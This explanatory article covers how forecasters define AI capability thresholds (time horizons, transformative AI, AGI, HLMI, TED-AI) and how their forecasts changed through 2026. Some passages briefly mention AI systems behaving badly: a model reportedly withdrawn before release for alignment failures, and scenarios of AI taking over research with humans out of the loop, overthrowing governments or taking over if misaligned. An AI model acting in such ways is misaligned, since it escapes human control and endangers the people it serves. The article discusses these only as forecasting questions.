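# Capability thresholds that forecasters expect to bring large societal effects from language models

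## What forecasters mean by a capability threshold and a model generation

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI system at which someone expects a large effect or requires a response. Forecasters use these thresholds to predict when AI will change the economy, scientific research or national security. AI companies and legislators use them to set when stronger safeguards must begin. As of early December 2026, most of the thresholds under debate concern language models and the agents built from them.

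A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word. Its developers then train it further on problems with checkable answers, reinforcing the steps that led to correct ones. To make an agent, they connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line and run it in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text, until the task is finished. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) defines "agentic capabilities" as the ability to plan, use tools and work autonomously toward goals over extended periods. Forecasts of large effects mostly depend on this ability, because replacing an engineer or running a project takes more than answering questions well.

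### Four kinds of threshold

Some thresholds are defined by an effect on society. For example, *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that superhuman AI will have an impact over the next decade "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". Another such threshold is "transformative AI", AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These thresholds describe what people care about, but nobody can confirm that one has been reached until the change has happened, and the change depends on investment, law and habit as well as on the AI.

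A threshold defined by comparison with people is easier to apply to a particular system. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human software engineers rather than the AI. No company has to make that choice, so deciding whether a model qualifies still takes judgement.

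Defining a threshold as a score on a measurement leaves less to judgement. The best-known measurement is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025 that has since been overtaken, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. A forecaster can set a threshold at a time horizon of, say, a month of skilled work.

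Defining thresholds this precisely has drawbacks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of explanations for readers, notes that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it. It also explains that METR does not report a horizon at 99% success because doing so would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an older example. By 2018 language models beat people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

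Finally, a threshold can trigger a safeguard or a legal duty. Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to stated levels of capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an "early warning" threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because a company that wants time to prepare has to set an early warning below the level at which it expects serious harm.

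Forecasters often use one kind of threshold to predict another, and the conversion can be the weakest part of the argument. The first version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. Lifland and colleagues now say this method has "huge weaknesses". They do not know what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. A language model could therefore reach every published score threshold while it remained unclear whether a company could dismiss its engineers, and such dismissals could happen some time before national statistics showed any effect.

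### Which date a forecast refers to

Two people who agree on a threshold may still have different dates in mind. After a company finishes training a model, its own staff start to use it, and the company may release it later. Customers adopt it over months or years, and the effects on output, employment or research appear even later.

These dates do differ in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #188*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI, that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before release and released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. It withdrew Astra because of alignment failures, meaning that the model did not behave as its developers intended. A capability can therefore exist inside a company and never reach the public in that form. According to the same issue, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with benchmark results and prices, before Mowshowitz could use it. For the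 last of these dates, Bengio and colleagues point out that people need time to build AI systems into their work, and that effects on society are harder to evaluate than answers to test questions.

In a November 2026 post, under the heading "Time Until What?", Mowshowitz listed the events that a forecast may refer to:

- the development of an AI system with particular capabilities
- some impact in the physical world
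- AI taking over AI research, with humans functionally out of the loop
- a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome
- a visible takeover by AI systems
- the death of everyone

The list leaves out the dates of release and wide use. This makes sense for someone mainly worried about loss of control, since a company could hand its research to a model it never sells. But those dates probably matter most to a reader who wants to know about jobs or prices.

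Press coverage tends to group forecasts of different events. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several alarmed statements from the same few weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected an "intelligence explosion", rapid AI progress that feeds on itself, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. These forecasts concern a process, a catastrophe and a level of ability, so it would be a mistake to average them. The magazine also described overthrow by May as an outlier and reported that the consensus, even in the AI safety community, was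 that such extreme risks were more likely a few years away.

Vague wording causes similar problems. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted, Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, worried that humanity might no longer be "in control" of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon objected that some people use the phrase for human extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment.

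### The current model and the next one

A model generation, as used here, is a newly trained model clearly stronger than its predecessor. People often ask whether current models can do something or whether the next generation will, but the answer is unclear unless they specify whether they mean public models or those still internal to a company.

Which model counts as "current" or "next generation" can depend on whether the speaker has access to unreleased models. Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is an example. METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI speeds up the company's research, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express, the study covered three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September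 to October. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models. In late October, then, the current model was the best Claude on sale for a customer but could be Model 4 for an Anthropic researcher, who might already have moved past the model the customer would call the next generation.

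Including internal models also changes the apparent trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI helping to build better AI), Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark scores from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier level.

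Version numbers are little help in identifying a model generation. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* recorded that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini models Hydrogen and Neon were all new by 19 November. The next model may be only weeks away, and it may not be stronger than the last. Hydrogen is a small model, and OpenAI had presented GPT-6.1 Sol as coming close to Astra's quality for less money. A forecaster who expects an effect from "the next generation" presumably does not mean a cheaper version of the current one.

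A model also has no single fixed level of ability. With more computing power, a company can let it reason for longer, or run many copies and keep the best result. With better tools, the model can look things up and test its own work. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* gives an example from late 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the longest published time horizon, at 2 hours and 42 minutes. CivAI thought the ranking was misleading because it covered only public models, and OpenAI was willing to sell models that took many minutes to respond, which Anthropic and Google rarely did. The gap between the companies was probably due in part to what they chose to sell. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies devote "like 10,000x" as much computing power to their own use of AI as members of the public use. Even if that loose figure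 is wrong, a company may see a model cross a threshold that the same model does not cross for a subscriber.

### Reading a median, a probability and a condition

Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years. Their median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance. This can differ from the year they consider most likely, because the distribution starts at the present and has a long tail that may stretch decades ahead. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls late in 2029 and the average date is later still. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its own uncertainty could grow if progress was slower than expected, because the probability would then spread over more years in the tail.

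In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described *AI 2027* as based on the prediction that 2027 was the most likely year for AI to automate coding, and reported a delay. Kokotajlo, however, said the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now a little longer still, at around 2030. A scenario also differs from a forecast. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agreed that the overall date and the shape of the trajectory were meant to be reasonable, but that many of the concrete details were individually unlikely.

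A forecaster's median can change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August, Kokotajlo was giving a 50% chance that a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), would be reached before 2029. A SAR is AI good enough that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. A chart of these dates should show the two milestones separately.

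Other forecasts fix the date and state the probability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives before 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then, that won't refute the forecast, because only a longer record of forecasts could show whether the forecasters' probabilities are reliable. The same forecasters call a Superhuman AI Researcher "likely" in 2027, and Mowshowitz puts it "under 50%" but not far under. These estimates may differ by only 10 or 20 percentage points, even though they sound opposed.

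A capability threshold is useful in a forecast only if people can tell afterwards whether it was reached. Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but has to make the prediction more precise before events can prove it right or wrong.

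Many forecasts also carry a condition. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn such a figure into a plain forecast, one needs the chance of a slowdown, *s*, and the chance of the event in each case:

P(event) = (1 − *s*) × P(event without a slowdown) + *s* × P(event with a slowdown)

In a made-up example, if an event has a 60% chance of happening without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the event's overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. It is likely if there is no slowdown but slightly unlikely overall. A slowdown is a real possibility. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, reports that Amodei urged the industry on 12 September to improve its models more slowly. Lifland and colleagues also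 call for a pause or a substantial slowing. If either happens, 2027 won't test their forecast, which assumes no slowdown.

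## Thresholds defined by the change they bring to society

"Transformative AI" is the best-known threshold defined by an effect rather than a particular capability. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how much attention AI deserved compared with other causes. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the organisation had considered effects worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year when judging ideas for US policy. For AI, Karnofsky thought it worth asking whether the effect could match the most significant developments in history, and therefore compared it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

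Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term than the two older ones, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means an intellect far better than people in virtually every domain. He reasoned that AI might change the world while lacking many human abilities. For example, it might greatly speed up a few important sciences and be poor at everything else.

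The comparison with past revolutions leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI qualifies if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages.
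- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The condition about wages concerns what AI is able to do, so AI could meet it while people were still earning all of those wages. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a think tank's report for European policymakers, instead paraphrases it as AI accounting for over half of world wages. That would presumably happen later, if at all, because AI that did half the world's paid work very cheaply would cost its users far less than half the world's wages.

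### How large the change has to be

Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution sets the bar very high, and many people who call AI "transformative" have something smaller in mind. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to sort this out with the help of economic history. They argue that all transformative change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Beyond that, changes differ in how many parts of life they affect and in how extreme they are. This gives three levels:

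| Level | Change the AI could bring | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life, probably with a widespread rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
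| Radically transformative | All of that, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's "transformative" corresponds to "radically transformative" on this scale. A forecast of "transformative AI" could therefore refer to change on the scale of electricity or of the industrial revolution, which would probably arrive at very different times. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought wider use of the AI that already existed, in surveillance or drone swarms, could plausibly bring narrowly transformative change without further technical advances. They suggested larger language models as one plausible route to the middle level, and associated the radical level with systems able to do most economically relevant tasks.

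They also found no historical case where one technology clearly caused radical change by itself. The industrial revolution seems to have come from several technologies interacting with other conditions. This makes the threshold "AI that precipitates a transition" hard to apply even in hindsight, because historians still disagree about how much the steam engine contributed.

CFG surveyed the alternative definitions, noted the lack of clarity, and chose a looser one, "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. This suits a report meant to cover many kinds of impact, but it doesn't specify what counts as "radical", a question Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had already raised.

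### Growth and profit

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, removed some of the judgement from the comparison with the industrial revolution by expressing it as a growth rate. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so a similar acceleration would take it to 20–30%. Cotra's definition assumes that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable. She wanted to estimate when such AI might arrive, to help Open Philanthropy choose between causes.

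Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, checked whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss Cotra's estimates. If growth was almost certain to stay near 3% until 2100, AI of this kind would not arrive this century. Davidson defined "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30% a year. World output has never grown that fast, but its growth rate has risen tenfold before. In the historical data Davidson used, it first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

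The argument that AI could bring another such increase depends on a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop stopped in the late nineteenth century, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth per person in the leading economies then settled at about 2% a year. If AI could replace human labour in production and research, extra output would pay for more AI, which would produce more ideas, and the loop would start again. One objection Davidson considered is that a few tasks AI cannot do would hold back everything else. In a survey of experts on long-run growth, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average under 5% a year to 2100, though the survey had not prompted them to think about advanced AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth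 by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has proposed a lower figure for a different purpose. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". He also mentioned 5% growth after inflation in developed countries. He offered the benchmark partly as a warning against building data centres faster than customers could find uses for them. Patel calculated that 10% growth would add about $10 trillion of output a year and asked why Microsoft was not then spending $800 billion on computing instead of $80 billion. Nadella answered that supply and demand have to match at some point.

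These growth rates differ more than they may seem to, and AI could pass Nadella's benchmark while still falling well short of Cotra's. At a constant annual growth rate *g*, an economy doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3%, 7 years at 10%, just under 4 years at 20% and a little over 2½ years at 30%.

The $100 billion profit threshold comes from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but the software developer Simon Willison points out that the agreement needed a more concrete definition because it depended on knowing when AGI had arrived. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, the agreement counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors,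 about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test of outperforming people. Reaching the threshold would have let OpenAI end certain agreements with Microsoft, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. By April 2026, Willison was calling the AGI clause dead.

METR groups the profit and growth definitions together as economic effects, but $100 billion in profit is a poor measure of social change. It is a total over several years and equals about 0.1% of what the world produces in a single year. A successful software company could earn that much without transforming anything. AI could also transform the economy while competition kept its developers' profits low. The figure made sense for dividing money between two companies, which is a different purpose from defining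 AGI.

### Whether anyone can forecast a vague threshold

Karnofsky considered high-certainty forecasts of transformative AI impossible, but was comfortable giving it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036. Critics ask how anyone would score such a forecast, because the industrial revolution is hard to use as a fixed standard. One critic calculated that the world economy almost tripled between about 1760 and 1840 but grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Software was essential to much of the later growth, so by that measure software may already have met the standard. Cotra's growth-rate threshold avoids this problem, but someone would still have to decide how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

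In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord defended the vague terms with an analogy. Hikers climbing a mountain into the clouds cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, because the mist thickens gradually. They still benefit from the idea of being inside it, because they know to rope themselves together beforehand. Ord's own threshold is the point at which AI brings dramatic changes to civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this point because anything people plan to finish after it is likely to be disrupted.

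A reader objected that these examples differ widely and that each is vague. People might argue for years over whether AI could take over, and it is unclear how to tell someone permanently unemployable from someone out of work. Ord accepted that the examples were vague and that one could happen without the others, but he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose.

Take a crisp alternative that forecasters have used, the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Ord made two points against it. The forecast can end up depending on the last few jobs, which people may reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, and these have little to do with whether AI is dangerous. And someone who wants to know the deadline for making AI safe needs a second forecast, of how the date for remote jobs relates to that deadline:

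date of the effect = date of the crisp threshold + lag

The lag can be negative, because AI might take over most research, and the deadline might pass, before AI can do 99% of remote jobs.

A vague threshold matters more when the forecast is narrow. Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. A dispute of four or five years over whether AI had qualified would barely affect a forecast that wide, but it would be longer than the entire range of a forecast of 2027 or 2028. Ord also concedes that such concepts become much less useful close to the boundary, and in early 2026 he thought it was already debatable whether AI had reached AGI. Forecasters with shorter timelines therefore have a stronger reason to define the threshold precisely. Comparing forecasts is difficult in either case, and in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July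 2026 interview, Ord says forecasters commonly make the mistake of using the same words for very different things.

### Three hard cases

All of the definitions above cover a future in which AI visibly multiplies economic growth, but only some cover other cases that many people would consider just as important.

| Definition | AI that could transform the economy but stays unused | AI that remakes mathematics while growth stays flat | An AI-driven catastrophe without growth |
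|---|---|---|---|
| A transition like the industrial revolution | No | Not unless major new technology follows | Yes, if the change is large enough |
| Able to do tasks worth over half of world wages | Probably | No | No |
| Potential for practically irreversible change | Yes | Probably, at the narrow level | Yes |
| World growth of 20–30% if used wherever profitable | Yes | No | No |
| Actual world growth of 10% | No | No | No |

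Whether an unused AI can meet one of these thresholds depends on the exact wording. Regulation or safety concerns might keep a very capable system out of the economy, or its developer might never release it. Nadella's benchmark requires actual growth. Cotra's depends on what would happen if people used the AI widely, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone refer to its "potential", and the Microsoft contract referred to an "ability" to generate profits. AI can meet these last three thresholds before anyone deploys it, but no statistic will show that it has, so someone has to estimate how the economy would have changed if people had used it.

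AI might do most of the work of proving theorems while the world economy carried on as before. This would be a profound change for mathematicians, and if it were irreversible, it would fit the narrow level. Karnofsky mentions AI that accelerates particular, highly important sciences while remaining limited elsewhere, but such AI would meet his threshold only if it led to a much wider transition. New mathematics can take decades to find a practical use, so the judgment of whether an AI met that threshold might change long after the AI was obsolete.

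Definitions based on economic growth work least well for catastrophes. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, considers AI transformative if someone uses it to design a virus that kills nearly everyone, or if a totalitarian state uses it to defeat its rivals and stay in power indefinitely. Such a pandemic would shrink the economy, while the dictatorship's economy might grow at an ordinary rate for a century. A threshold of 10% or 30% growth would therefore be of little use to someone worried mainly about these outcomes.

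Even when a threshold defined by its effects fits the case, it takes a long time to confirm that it has been crossed. One year of fast growth could be a recovery from a recession, so economists would want several years of data before agreeing that the trend had changed. They would then have to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies such as electricity often raise productivity only after many complementary inventions. Convergence Analysis considers it very uncertain how long the delay would be for transformative AI.

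This delay is a serious problem for anyone who has to prepare. Ord argues that the uncertainty is unlikely to clear until the events are happening, when it will be too late for anything but knee-jerk responses. Forecasters therefore look for capabilities that should appear before the effect. Surveys often ask when AI will match people at some share of tasks, usually between 80% and 100%. Researchers at Google DeepMind set a lower threshold, AI that is better than at least half of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks, and suggested that reaching it might bring rapid social change. Evaluators can test for such capabilities before the effects appear in national statistics, but anyone who plans around one still needs Ord's second forecast, of how long the effect will take to follow.

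## Thresholds defined by matching human workers and experts

Thresholds that compare AI with people sound similar but differ in which people they use, which tasks they include, how much the AI may cost, and whether physical work counts. Changes in wording have moved forecasts by decades.

### Five definitions of human-level AI

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is the most loosely defined of the terms. According to METR's overview of definitions, one from 1997 required AI that people could use in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, which includes a lot of physical work. OpenAI's definition, which covers "most economically valuable work", doesn't specify whether the work of a builder or a nurse counts. METR reserves the term for AI that could do nearly all non-physical work as well as experts, including difficult projects that last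 months. Researchers at Google DeepMind defined five levels instead. The lowest, "Emerging", means matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks, and the highest, "Superhuman", means outperforming every skilled person.

"High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers, and its meaning has changed from one survey to another. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses a much stricter definition, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical tasks such as plumbing and surgery. Respondents may ignore only the aspects of a task where being human is an inherent advantage, such as being accepted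 as a jury member.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised a more commercial threshold, the "drop-in remote worker", in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. A company could take on this agent like a new employee. It would join the company's messaging system, learn the job from colleagues and documents, use the same software as everyone else and work independently for weeks to finish a large project. It needs no body and only has to match a competent employee, but it has to do the whole job, including the parts nobody has written down, without the company reorganising around it.

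Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Each "genius" is a copy of the "powerful AI" that Anthropic predicts for early 2027, and can work alone for days or weeks. MIT Technology Review Insights' *The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025), a sponsored article, lists the physical world among the interfaces such an AI could use. In Amodei's essay, the AI has no body but can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. "Country" refers to the number of copies. Amodei imagines millions, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A company could therefore have an AI of this quality and still lack the chips to run enough copies to reach the threshold.

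The AI Futures Project defines TED-AI as AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. These could be different thresholds. Most white-collar work does not require a top expert, so AI might automate nearly all of it before it could beat the best barristers and mathematicians at their jobs.

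| Threshold | Whose performance is the bar | Which tasks | Cost and reliability | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI) | Humans, without saying which | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Unclear |
| AGI (METR) | Experts | The vast majority of non-physical work, including months-long projects | Not stated | No |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper as well as better | Yes |
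| Drop-in remote worker | A competent employee | A whole remote job | Presumably competitive with a salary, and reliable enough to leave alone for weeks | No |
| Country of geniuses | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields | Millions of fast copies, with no price stated | Only through equipment that a computer can control |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Not stated | No |

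None of these definitions gives an error rate, which an employer would want to know before letting the AI work unsupervised. Including physical work in a definition can also make the forecast date much later. Someone could consistently expect TED-AI in 2028 and HLMI in 2040, because AI that outperforms every expert at desk work may still lack a machine that can rewire a house. METR suggests that AGI could speed up robotics research, which would shorten the gap.

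### How wording moves the forecasts

The clearest example comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts ran in October 2023 and published in 2024. All 2,778 participants had published at one of six leading AI venues. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and another was about "full automation of labour", which is reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

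Half the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth probability curve to each of the 1,714 responses and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, compared with 2116 for full automation of labour.

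These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every occupation. Yet the respondents' date for occupations is 69 years later than their date for tasks. Some of them may have taken "automation" to mean actual use in workplaces, despite the instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same mistake when it says the estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind awkward parts of a job that the word "task" does not.

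The answers were also unstable. In the 2022 survey, the corresponding dates were 2060 and 2164, so one forecast moved 13 years closer in fourteen months and the other moved 48. Over the longer term, the forecast dates haven't moved steadily closer either. The respondents Müller and Bostrom polled in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of HLMI by around 2040–2050. Ten years later, AI Impacts got an answer in the same range for a much more demanding version of the threshold, which suggests that expectations had risen by more than the dates alone indicate.

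The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, runs a panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records on other subjects. In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave 2050 as the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

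This figure depends on an unusual definition. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and for the year in which that would happen. This avoids an argument over wording, but it makes the forecast partly about the panel's opinions. A member who thought AI already qualified could still answer 2040 if they didn't expect a majority to agree until then, so the forecast year could be well after the capability arrives.

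The institute had trouble reporting the answers to a similar question in 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked panel members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the panel had forecast other people's votes. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected about a quarter of the panel to judge it rapid, would have given the same answer. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then changed its report to match the question it had asked.

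Surveys also go out of date quickly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI solved one of these in September 2026. AI has moved fastest in mathematics, so we shouldn't assume that the researchers were 28 years out on everything. But anyone who quotes 2047 for HLMI should probably mention that the respondents who gave that date had not yet seen most of the progress described here.

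Forecasting platforms have given earlier dates than the researcher surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, reports that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power fall in the 2030s. MIT Technology Review Insights reported in August 2025 that aggregate forecasts gave at least a 50% chance of "several AGI milestones" by 2028. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, since reaching several milestones is presumably easier than reaching AGI.

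### Expectations at the end of 2026

Several forecasters who follow the AI companies closely now give much earlier dates. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They based it mainly on estimates of when AI could take over AI research and how quickly it would then improve itself, not on watching AI take over office jobs one by one. If automated research is slower than they expect, their date for TED-AI would also be later.

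Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind attracted more attention, partly because he had been a prominent sceptic of short timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, an essay of 13 November, Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, quotes his new view that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, and "possibly only a couple of months". According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*, he also expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for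 his change of mind was the speed of progress in mathematics.

Patel had changed his view by mid-October. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes him telling the economist Tyler Cowen that systems matching humans "across all cognitive domains" were a couple of years away. Patel also described a conversation with someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. When he asked why, the person cited inside information but would not describe it.

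These changes have overlapping sources, so they don't independently confirm one another. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest influence on their update, and The Long Game lists the same report among the references for its interview with Patel. Many of these people also read each other's work and talk to employees of the same few companies. If METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research proves too high, several forecasts will probably move back at the same time.

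Amodei's own forecast allows for later dates than the company's prediction of early 2027 might suggest. In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he put the country of geniuses a few years away. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, notes that Amodei gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility, but worries that some people have begun to treat it as the baseline. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil still gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

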